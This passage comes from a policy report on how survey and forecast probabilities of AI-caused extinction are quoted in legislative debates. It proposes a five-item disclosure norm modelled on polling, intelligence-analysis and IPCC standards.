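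Grace replies that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001 per cent, and feels they must enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also asks what the many answers of 10 or 50 per cent could mean if 5 means almost nothing. As far as she knows, no one has repeated the experiment. She adds that the researchers who have thought most about the subject, and so have probably come across other rare events, don't give lower figures. These are good reasons to doubt that the median researcher really believes the chance is one in a million. They do less to rule out that a researcher who says 5 per cent would have said 1 or 0.5 if the question had included some rare events for comparison.

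An opponent could truthfully report that American graduates put the risk of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million, but it would be selective to leave out the 2 per cent from the same sample. An advocate would also be selective if they cited the 2 per cent to show that the public is worried without mentioning how far the estimate fell.

### What the disagreement among experts shows

The commentator Richard Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. He describes a chart of experts' answers from 2022, in which estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1 to 100 per cent and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by the same amount. He also cites AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, in which a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less, the median was 10 per cent, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more.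 He writes that people can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here "the field can't agree on anything".

The experts' disagreement doesn't support a low estimate. If their answers were spread evenly on Hanania's scale, a third would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent, a third between 1 and 10, and a third between 10 and 100. The median would be about 3 per cent, but the mean would be about 14. A listener who took the disagreement seriously and trusted every expert equally would end up with the mean, and so would be more worried than the typical expert. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that an average of guesses is still a guess, since all the experts may share the same biases. That is a reason to distrust the mean, but not a reason to think the true risk is smaller.

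How much the disagreement matters also depends on the law. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 per cent would expect the law to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and one who puts it at 25 per cent would expect a reduction of 2.5 points. Both might support a cheap requirement to report dangerous incidents, but they could reasonably disagree about halting development for ten years, because one expects 25 times the benefit. A reader of Hanania's article comments that estimates of 2 and 17 per cent call for much the same response, which is probably true for cheap measures.

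Three-quarters of the respondents in 2024 gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 1 per cent chance. Opponents who say that experts can't agree on anything omit this majority view. But advocates of an expensive law can't rely on that 1 per cent alone, because the case for a ten-year halt may depend on the higher answers.

### Decisions without a stated number

Grace argues that a government that refuses to estimate the risk is still guessing at it, because rushing or regulating a technology is a bet on the size of its benefits and harms. The implied guess is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose a law would cost 10 billion dollars a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost 100 trillion. The law pays for itself if that chance is above 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000, without the law. A legislator who accepts these figures but rejects the law as too expensive is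 acting as if the chance were lower, even if she says nobody can know it.

But the legislator may not accept that the law would halve the chance of a disaster. She might think it would do nothing, or would move development to countries with weaker rules. Her vote is then weak evidence of how likely she thinks a disaster is, because even a 50 per cent risk is no reason to pass a law that doesn't reduce it. The reply is sound against opponents who say only that a law costs too much. It is weaker against those who say it wouldn't work, though they are also guessing about its effect.

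A remark by Narayanan and Kapoor shows how hard it is to avoid using numbers. They note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They write that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their own limit at roughly 0.015 per cent. They don't claim that this is the true risk, but they have a view about which probabilities should reassure people.

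Replacing a figure with words can also mislead. Friedman, a political scientist, recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", while Kennedy took it as encouraging. If an expert tells a legislator that the risk from AI is "real" or "remote", the legislator will still imagine some probability, and the expert won't know which. A figure would make the expert's judgment clearer, but wouldn't be a reason to believe it. The Joint Chiefs' 30 per cent was also a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement.

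### Low forecasts that count on regulation

Low forecasts made on the assumption that AI will be regulated, like some in the 2022 tournament, can't show that regulation is unnecessary. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates this with a large asteroid heading for Earth. Governments would try to deflect it. Even if everyone were certain they would succeed, and the risk of extinction were therefore close to zero, it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needed to deflect it.

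This objection is valid, but arithmetic limits its effect. A person's overall estimate must be at least the probability she gives to there being no regulation, multiplied by the risk she sees without it. If she puts the overall risk at 0.38 per cent and the chance of regulation at 50 per cent, she can put the risk without regulation at no more than 0.76 per cent. To put it at 5 per cent, she would have to think regulation at least 92 per cent likely.

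Forecasters may be nearly certain that governments will regulate AI. The 2026 panel's 50 per cent chance of a government restricting an AI release covers only the years to 2030, and someone could reasonably be much surer that governments will act by 2100. An advocate who dismisses every low forecast because it assumes regulation should therefore show that the forecasters were nearly certain of regulation. An opponent who cites the 0.38 per cent has to show that the forecasters would have given a similar figure without regulation.

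The reader who raised the asteroid example doubts that anyone can define what the risk from AI would be without human countermeasures. A forecaster can ignore what people might do about an asteroid, and can assume for climate change that nobody has a reason to cut emissions. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

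That conclusion is too strong for a debate about laws. A pollster can ask respondents to assume only that governments do nothing new, leaving companies' commercial reasons for safety in place. The condition Kestin and Soares added at Harvard was close to this, but their audience was self-selected, so its answers are weak evidence of what doubters would say. If superforecasters answered the same question and still gave well under 1 per cent, opponents of regulation would have a much better figure than any they cite now.

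Assuming that governments won't restrict AI development could also lower some estimates. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that restrictions make extinction more likely, and who expects governments to impose them, would give a lower figure under that assumption.

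## What a speaker should disclose with a catastrophe figure

No speaker can recite a whole survey, so speakers should have to disclose only the facts that could change a listener's mind about the law under discussion. A calculation with invented numbers helps identify those facts.

### Which omissions can change the verdict

Suppose an AI catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and a proposed rule would remove a tenth of the risk at a cost of 0.3 units. The rule's expected benefit is the loss times the probability of the catastrophe times the share of the risk removed. At a probability of 5 per cent, that is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 units, so the rule is worth having. The break-even probability, at which the benefit equals the cost, is 3 per cent.

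The table uses four probabilities and several costs. The 0.4 per cent is the superforecasters' rounded median for extinction by 2100. The other three probabilities are AI Impacts' median for 2023 and its median and mean for December 2024.

| | 0.4% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of the rule | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Worth a cost of 0.03? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worth a cost of 0.3? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
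| Worth a cost of 1.2? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Worth a cost of 2? | No | No | No | No |

If the rule's cost is 0.3, an advocate who quotes the mean of 18 per cent instead of the median of 10 makes the rule look almost twice as useful, but the verdict stays the same. Citing superforecasters instead of researchers reverses the verdict. At a cost of 1.2, the median and the mean of the same survey lead to opposite verdicts, so a speaker who gives only one of them has decided the question for the listener. At a cost of 0.03 or 2, the verdict is the same whichever of the four figures the speaker picks.

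The comparison between the groups is a little unfair, because the researchers' figures also cover severe disempowerment and have no date. The 2022 tournament allows a fairer comparison because its AI specialists and superforecasters judged the same event. The specialists' median of 3 per cent is exactly the break-even point for a cost of 0.3. If the rule cost 0.2, the specialists' figure would justify it but the superforecasters' would not.

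Leaving out part of the event can also change whether a law seems worth its cost. Suppose a researcher's 5 per cent is made up of 2.5 per cent for extinction and 2.5 per cent for severe disempowerment. A listener who wants a law only against extinction should expect a benefit of 0.25 units, less than the cost of 0.3. She can't work this out if the speaker describes the event only as "extinction".

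The time window matters most when a rule has running costs. A rule that cost 0.3 units a year would cost about 22 units by 2100. If the risk over that period is 5 per cent, the expected benefit would be 0.5 units. Without a date, the listener doesn't know how many years of costs to compare with the benefit.

How much non-response matters depends on the cost of the rule. Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023, 15 per cent replied, and their mean answer to the general question was 16.2 per cent. For a rule with a break-even probability of 3 per cent, the mean among everyone contacted would fall below break-even only if non-respondents averaged less than 0.7 per cent, which would be a very large gap between the two groups. For a rule that cost 0.7 units, with a break-even probability of 7 per cent, non-respondents would only have to average less than 5.4 per cent, which is much easier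 to believe.

A listener who mishears the threshold share "half gave at least 10 per cent" as a 50 per cent chance will expect a benefit of 5 units. One who hears it correctly can work out that the group's mean is at least 5 per cent, which puts the benefit at 0.5 units or more. That justifies the rule if it costs 0.3, but it isn't enough to judge a rule that costs 1.2, because the share doesn't show how far above 5 per cent the mean lies.

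No catastrophe figure shows how much of the risk a rule would remove. If the rule removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even probability would rise to 30 per cent and none of the four figures would justify the rule. Sarma and colleagues add that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions because they differ in their aims, options and tolerance for risk. Disclosure won't end such disagreements, but it can help people see that they aren't arguing about the probability.

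### What existing rules require

Several professions already have rules for reporting uncertain numbers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, amended in June 2026, requires members who publish a survey to disclose at once who paid for it, the exact wording of the questions, whom they studied and how they recruited them, the survey dates, and how many people answered. Members must also disclose any earlier passage in the questionnaire that might have influenced the answers, such as the argument by Stuart Russell in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

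Members have to supply the data behind a response rate, or the number of people behind a subgroup's result, only if someone asks, and then within 30 days. The dispute over the "half of AI researchers" slogan was mostly about two such numbers, the 17 per cent response rate and the 162 people who answered the question about control. Under a norm for catastrophe figures, speakers should disclose both kinds of number immediately.

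AAPOR asks members for a balanced and accurate account of their results, but it doesn't tell them whether to lead with the median, the mean or a threshold share. It reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, so a pollster who follows its code couldn't call the answers of 241 chatbots a survey.

This report has little evidence that the rules have changed what pollsters do. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021) lists what organisations that join a voluntary scheme promise to publish with each survey. Even full compliance by members would prove little, since pollsters who already disclosed everything had the least to lose by joining.

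Like witnesses testifying about AI, intelligence analysts describe possible disasters to people who may act on the description. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for these descriptions in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203. It requires analysts to make the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clear, state the assumptions on which a judgment depends, and acknowledge significant information against it. If two agencies differ significantly, analysts should tell the reader.

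ODNI also ties phrases to percentages. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. These phrases work badly for AI catastrophe. The researchers' median of 5 per cent falls on the border between them, their later median of 10 and mean of 18 both count as "very unlikely", and the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent is below the scale. A legislator who hears "very unlikely" can't tell whether a rule with a break-even probability of 12 per cent is worth its cost, so a speaker should give the number.

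Under Directive 203, analysts may state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgment. In 2015, ODNI banned sentences that combine the two, because senior readers had complained that they couldn't follow them. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which uses information up to April 2019, concludes that the changes "did not curtail the confusion". Agencies still disagreed about what a level of confidence meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper doesn't assess the likelihood phrases, and ODNI approved another revision in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Still, people who are required to attach a vague label to their judgments can easily start choosing it out of habit, so that it tells readers little.

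In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) give similar advice to scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They ask the scientists to provide a "traceable account" of the evidence and assumptions behind each key finding, and to report the certainty of a conditional finding separately from the certainty of its condition. When the scientists have enough information, they should give a range or a full distribution instead of a verbal description. They should also describe the extremes, because an improbable outcome can do great harm.

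Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people find a 10 per cent chance of dying more alarming than a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. They also reserve "about as likely as not" for probabilities of 33 to 66 per cent, and tell authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge. By that standard, a speaker who cites Geoffrey Irving's 50 per cent chance that "we all die" should include the explanation he gave with it, that many basic questions about AI remain open.

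The IPCC kept this guidance for its Sixth Assessment Report, and authors have used its terms more and more often. But in the special reports of 2018 and 2019, statements of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters and nearly absent from the summaries that politicians read. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors and found that the respondents' interpretations agreed only partly with the guidance. Senators are unlikely to read the terms as intended if the scientists who apply them don't always do so.

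A medical treatment can "halve the risk" whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 in a million, so CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, recommends giving both the relative and the absolute effect for outcomes such as death. The same advice would help speakers who cite the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid, which is more than a twelvefold increase but less than one percentage point. For the risk by 2100, the increase is only fivefold but amounts to eight percentage points.

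### A norm of five items

All these rules are for people who produce figures. In the AI debate, most of the errors came from people who repeated figures, so the norm has to be short enough for a campaigner, a reporter or a senator to use. It includes one requirement from the pollsters and two each from the intelligence analysts and the climate scientists.

| What to disclose | Nearest existing rule | What the listener can then judge |
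|---|---|---|
| The exact event and its time window | ODNI: the nature and timing of the outcome | Whether the law addresses this event, and how many years of costs to count |
| Any condition the respondents had to assume | Mastrandrea and colleagues: report conditional findings separately | Whether the estimate already includes some regulation |
| Who was asked, when, and how many answered | AAPOR: population, dates and number of answers | Whose view it is, and how much non-response could change it |
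| The median and the quartiles | Mastrandrea and colleagues: a range of percentiles | How far the group disagrees |
| The best-known figure pointing the other way | ODNI: significant contrary information | Whether another group or question would reverse the verdict |

In December 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent, and the quartiles, the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list, were 1 and 25 per cent. A listener whose break-even probability is 3 per cent can tell from these three numbers that more than half of the respondents gave a higher figure. If hers is 30 per cent, she can tell that at least three-quarters gave a lower one. She could not learn both from the mean, or from the share of respondents above a single threshold.

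The fifth item specifies the best-known opposing figure because a speaker can usually identify it without searching the literature, and because the listener has probably heard it and wondered how both figures can be true. The norm leaves out the climate scientists' advice to give the chance of survival as well as the chance of death, because a listener can work out one from the other, whereas she has to be told an opposing estimate such as the superforecasters'.

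A speaker who follows the norm may still lead with whichever figure suits the argument. An advocate can open with the mean of 18 per cent and an opponent with 0.4 per cent, provided each also discloses the rest.

### Three claims rewritten

Aaron Scher, the campaigner who spoke on Washington State television, said that the median researcher gives AI roughly a one in ten chance of killing everyone if people go on developing it. A version with all the items could read:

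In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. For most of them, the question gave no date by which this would happen. About one in ten of those invited replied, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A quarter said 1 per cent or less, and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent.

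Scher gives up the phrase "killing everyone", which the survey doesn't support, but he keeps the number, which still sounds serious. The superforecasters' figure will weaken his case for an expensive law, but his opponents would have cited it anyway.

From the other side comes the headline "Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse". It reports a share of people, so it has no median or quartiles, and the exact question takes the place of the event:

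In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. The team invited nearly 100,000 researchers, and 3,718 answered. About 3 per cent of those who answered named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. In a survey by AI Impacts that December, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 per cent.

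This version supports only a more modest argument, that researchers who think about AI's dangers mostly have other ones in mind.

The press claim is the one from January 2024, that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A headline has room for very little, but "Typical AI researcher in survey sees 5% risk of human extinction 'or similar'" is short and accurate. The first paragraph could supply the rest:

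In October 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI advances will one day cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16 per cent, and at least a quarter said 19 per cent or more. Fifteen per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded to the survey. Superforecasters have put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent.

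A reporter takes no side in the argument, so no single figure represents the opposing view. The paragraph therefore gives one figure above the median and one below it. It omits the exact quartiles, which a careful reporter could calculate from the anonymised answers that AI Impacts published.

One person's estimate needs less disclosure. Someone who quotes Evan Hubinger should say that his estimate is for AI killing all humans within ten years, that he works at Anthropic, and that he said present chatbots pose a low risk. Someone who cites Yann LeCun's opposing estimate of below 0.01 per cent should say that the number comes from a campaign group's list and has no date.

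### Objections

The rewritten claims are 72 to 85 words long, and the longest takes a little over half a minute to say aloud. That is fine for a committee hearing or an article but far too long for a slogan or a short television answer. For those, the break-even example suggests keeping the event, the name of the group and the opposing figure. A speaker could say: "The median researcher in a 2024 survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent, while superforecasters put extinction alone below 1 per cent." That is 31 words, and the speaker can publish the rest in writing. Awkward disclosures can also be short. Sarma and colleagues disclose in one sentence that language models did most of the drafting of their report.

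Nobody could enforce the norm on everyone who talks about AI. AAPOR can investigate a member after a formal complaint, and ODNI reviews analysts' reports and has an independent official who hears concerns about bias, but campaigners have no such supervisor. The norm would rely on opponents, who have every reason to point out a missing item and can check the five items in a few minutes. This works for omissions that help one side but fails when both sides leave out the same thing, as they often do with severe disempowerment, because neither gains much by correcting the other.

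A speaker could also follow the norm exactly and still mislead, by rushing through the caveats or picking a weak opposing figure. She might also pair figures for different events, for example by setting the 21.5 per cent from the MIT and Queensland study against the 0.3 per cent from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, as though both groups had judged the same thing. The speaker should therefore choose an opposing figure for the closest available event and time window, and mention any remaining difference.

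Intelligence analysts got into the habit of writing "moderate" for their level of confidence because each rating calls for a fresh judgment and the middle option is the safest. Disclosures about a catastrophe figure could become just as routine if they relied on judgment. Four of the five items to disclose are facts that a critic can look up. Only "best-known" needs judgment, and if a speaker chooses an obscure figure, the audience will know a better-known one.

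A harder objection is that disclosure may make the numbers look more reliable than they are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that p(doom) hides vague fears behind "a facade of quantification". Quartiles and response rates could make that facade more convincing. A listener who hears that 1,489 researchers answered, with a median of 10 percent and quartiles of 1 and 25 percent, may take the result for something like a physical measurement.

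Mastrandrea and colleagues advise climate scientists not to assign even a level of confidence when a process is poorly known, and to explain what the process depends on instead. Anyone who applied that advice strictly to AI would stop quoting probabilities of extinction. But people will go on quoting them, and listeners learn more from "10 per cent" with its quartiles than from the figure alone, because the gap between quartiles of 1 and 25 per cent is the clearest sign that the respondents were guessing.

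Speakers can reduce the danger by rounding, so that the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent becomes "about 0.4 per cent", and by adding a sentence such as "These are judgments, not measurements", which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to understand. Grace defends the surveys but also calls the forecasts rough estimates. She thinks they should often lead to urgent further study of AI's dangers instead of decisions that depend on the exact numbers.

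The strongest objection to a disclosure norm is that it burdens only people who give numbers. An advocate who says "10 per cent" must add four sentences of context, while an opponent who says that extinction is science fiction, or that the law would give China the lead, needn't add any. Since the best-known opponents of AI laws rarely quote a probability, the norm would mostly constrain one side. It would also reward vagueness, because an advocate could avoid it by saying "a serious risk".

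Anyone who argues for or against a law on the grounds of catastrophe should be ready to say at what probability they would change their mind, even if they cite no figure themselves. Suppose an opponent of the rule in the example answers 10 per cent, when the break-even probability was 3 per cent. Then she must think that the rule costs about 1 unit instead of 0.3, that it removes only 3 per cent of the risk instead of 10, or that the loss would be smaller than 100. The two sides can argue about any of these estimates. If she answers that no probability would persuade her because the law wouldn't work, the listener learns that the dispute is about the law's effectiveness and not about the danger.

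ODNI similarly prohibits analysts from avoiding a difficult judgment to lower their risk of being wrong. For politicians and campaigners, such a rule could only be a convention.

### Survey authors, newsrooms and witnesses

Survey researchers could adopt the norm most easily, and their wording reaches everyone who quotes them. Including the median and quartiles in the abstract of AI Impacts' 2023 paper would have given reporters something better to copy than its range for the share of respondents above a threshold probability. Survey researchers could also publish a sentence for others to quote that describes the full event, and describe it in full in their own headings.

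Survey teams can also correct misuse of their figures. AAPOR requires members to correct factual distortions of their data, though not differences of interpretation, in a forum as close as possible to the one where they released the data. Grace's long defence of the AI Impacts surveys is partly a correction of this kind, but it came more than two and a half years after the New York Times essay that compared AI to an unsafe aeroplane. It mainly replies to critics who underrated the survey and deals less with campaigners who overstated its results. A survey team that corrected both kinds of error within days would be more useful and would look more neutral.

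Survey researchers can't control how the news media report individuals' estimates, which dominated the news in September 2026, but newsrooms can. An editor could add a few lines to the style guide that tell reporters to name the statistic, state the whole event and the date, and never turn a share of people into a probability. A copy editor with that list would have caught IFLScience's confusion of the median with the mean, and the articles that changed Hubinger's ten-year window to 2030. Reporters can also supply the opposing figure when the person they quote doesn't. These measures don't cover posts that no editor reviews, such as Jacob Coxon's post on X about AI killing everyone, which had 24 million views.

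Legislatures have the most control over a speaker. A committee can ask each witness who intends to cite a catastrophe figure to send the five items in writing before the hearing. Length is then no longer a problem, and staff can check the items against the source. The committee can also ask every witness, including those who plan to give no figure, for the probability at which they would change their mind. Unlike a general law on quoting probabilities, neither request would restrict what anyone may say in public.

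A chair might apply the requirement strictly to the other party's witnesses and forget it for her own. Standing rules for all witnesses would make this harder, though not impossible.

A committee could also ask whether the figure describes the harm the bill addresses, a question that campaigners and reporters have less reason to ask. A witness can fill in all five items correctly and still give a figure for a different event. Anyone who quoted an extinction estimate for or against California's SB 1047 would have done this.
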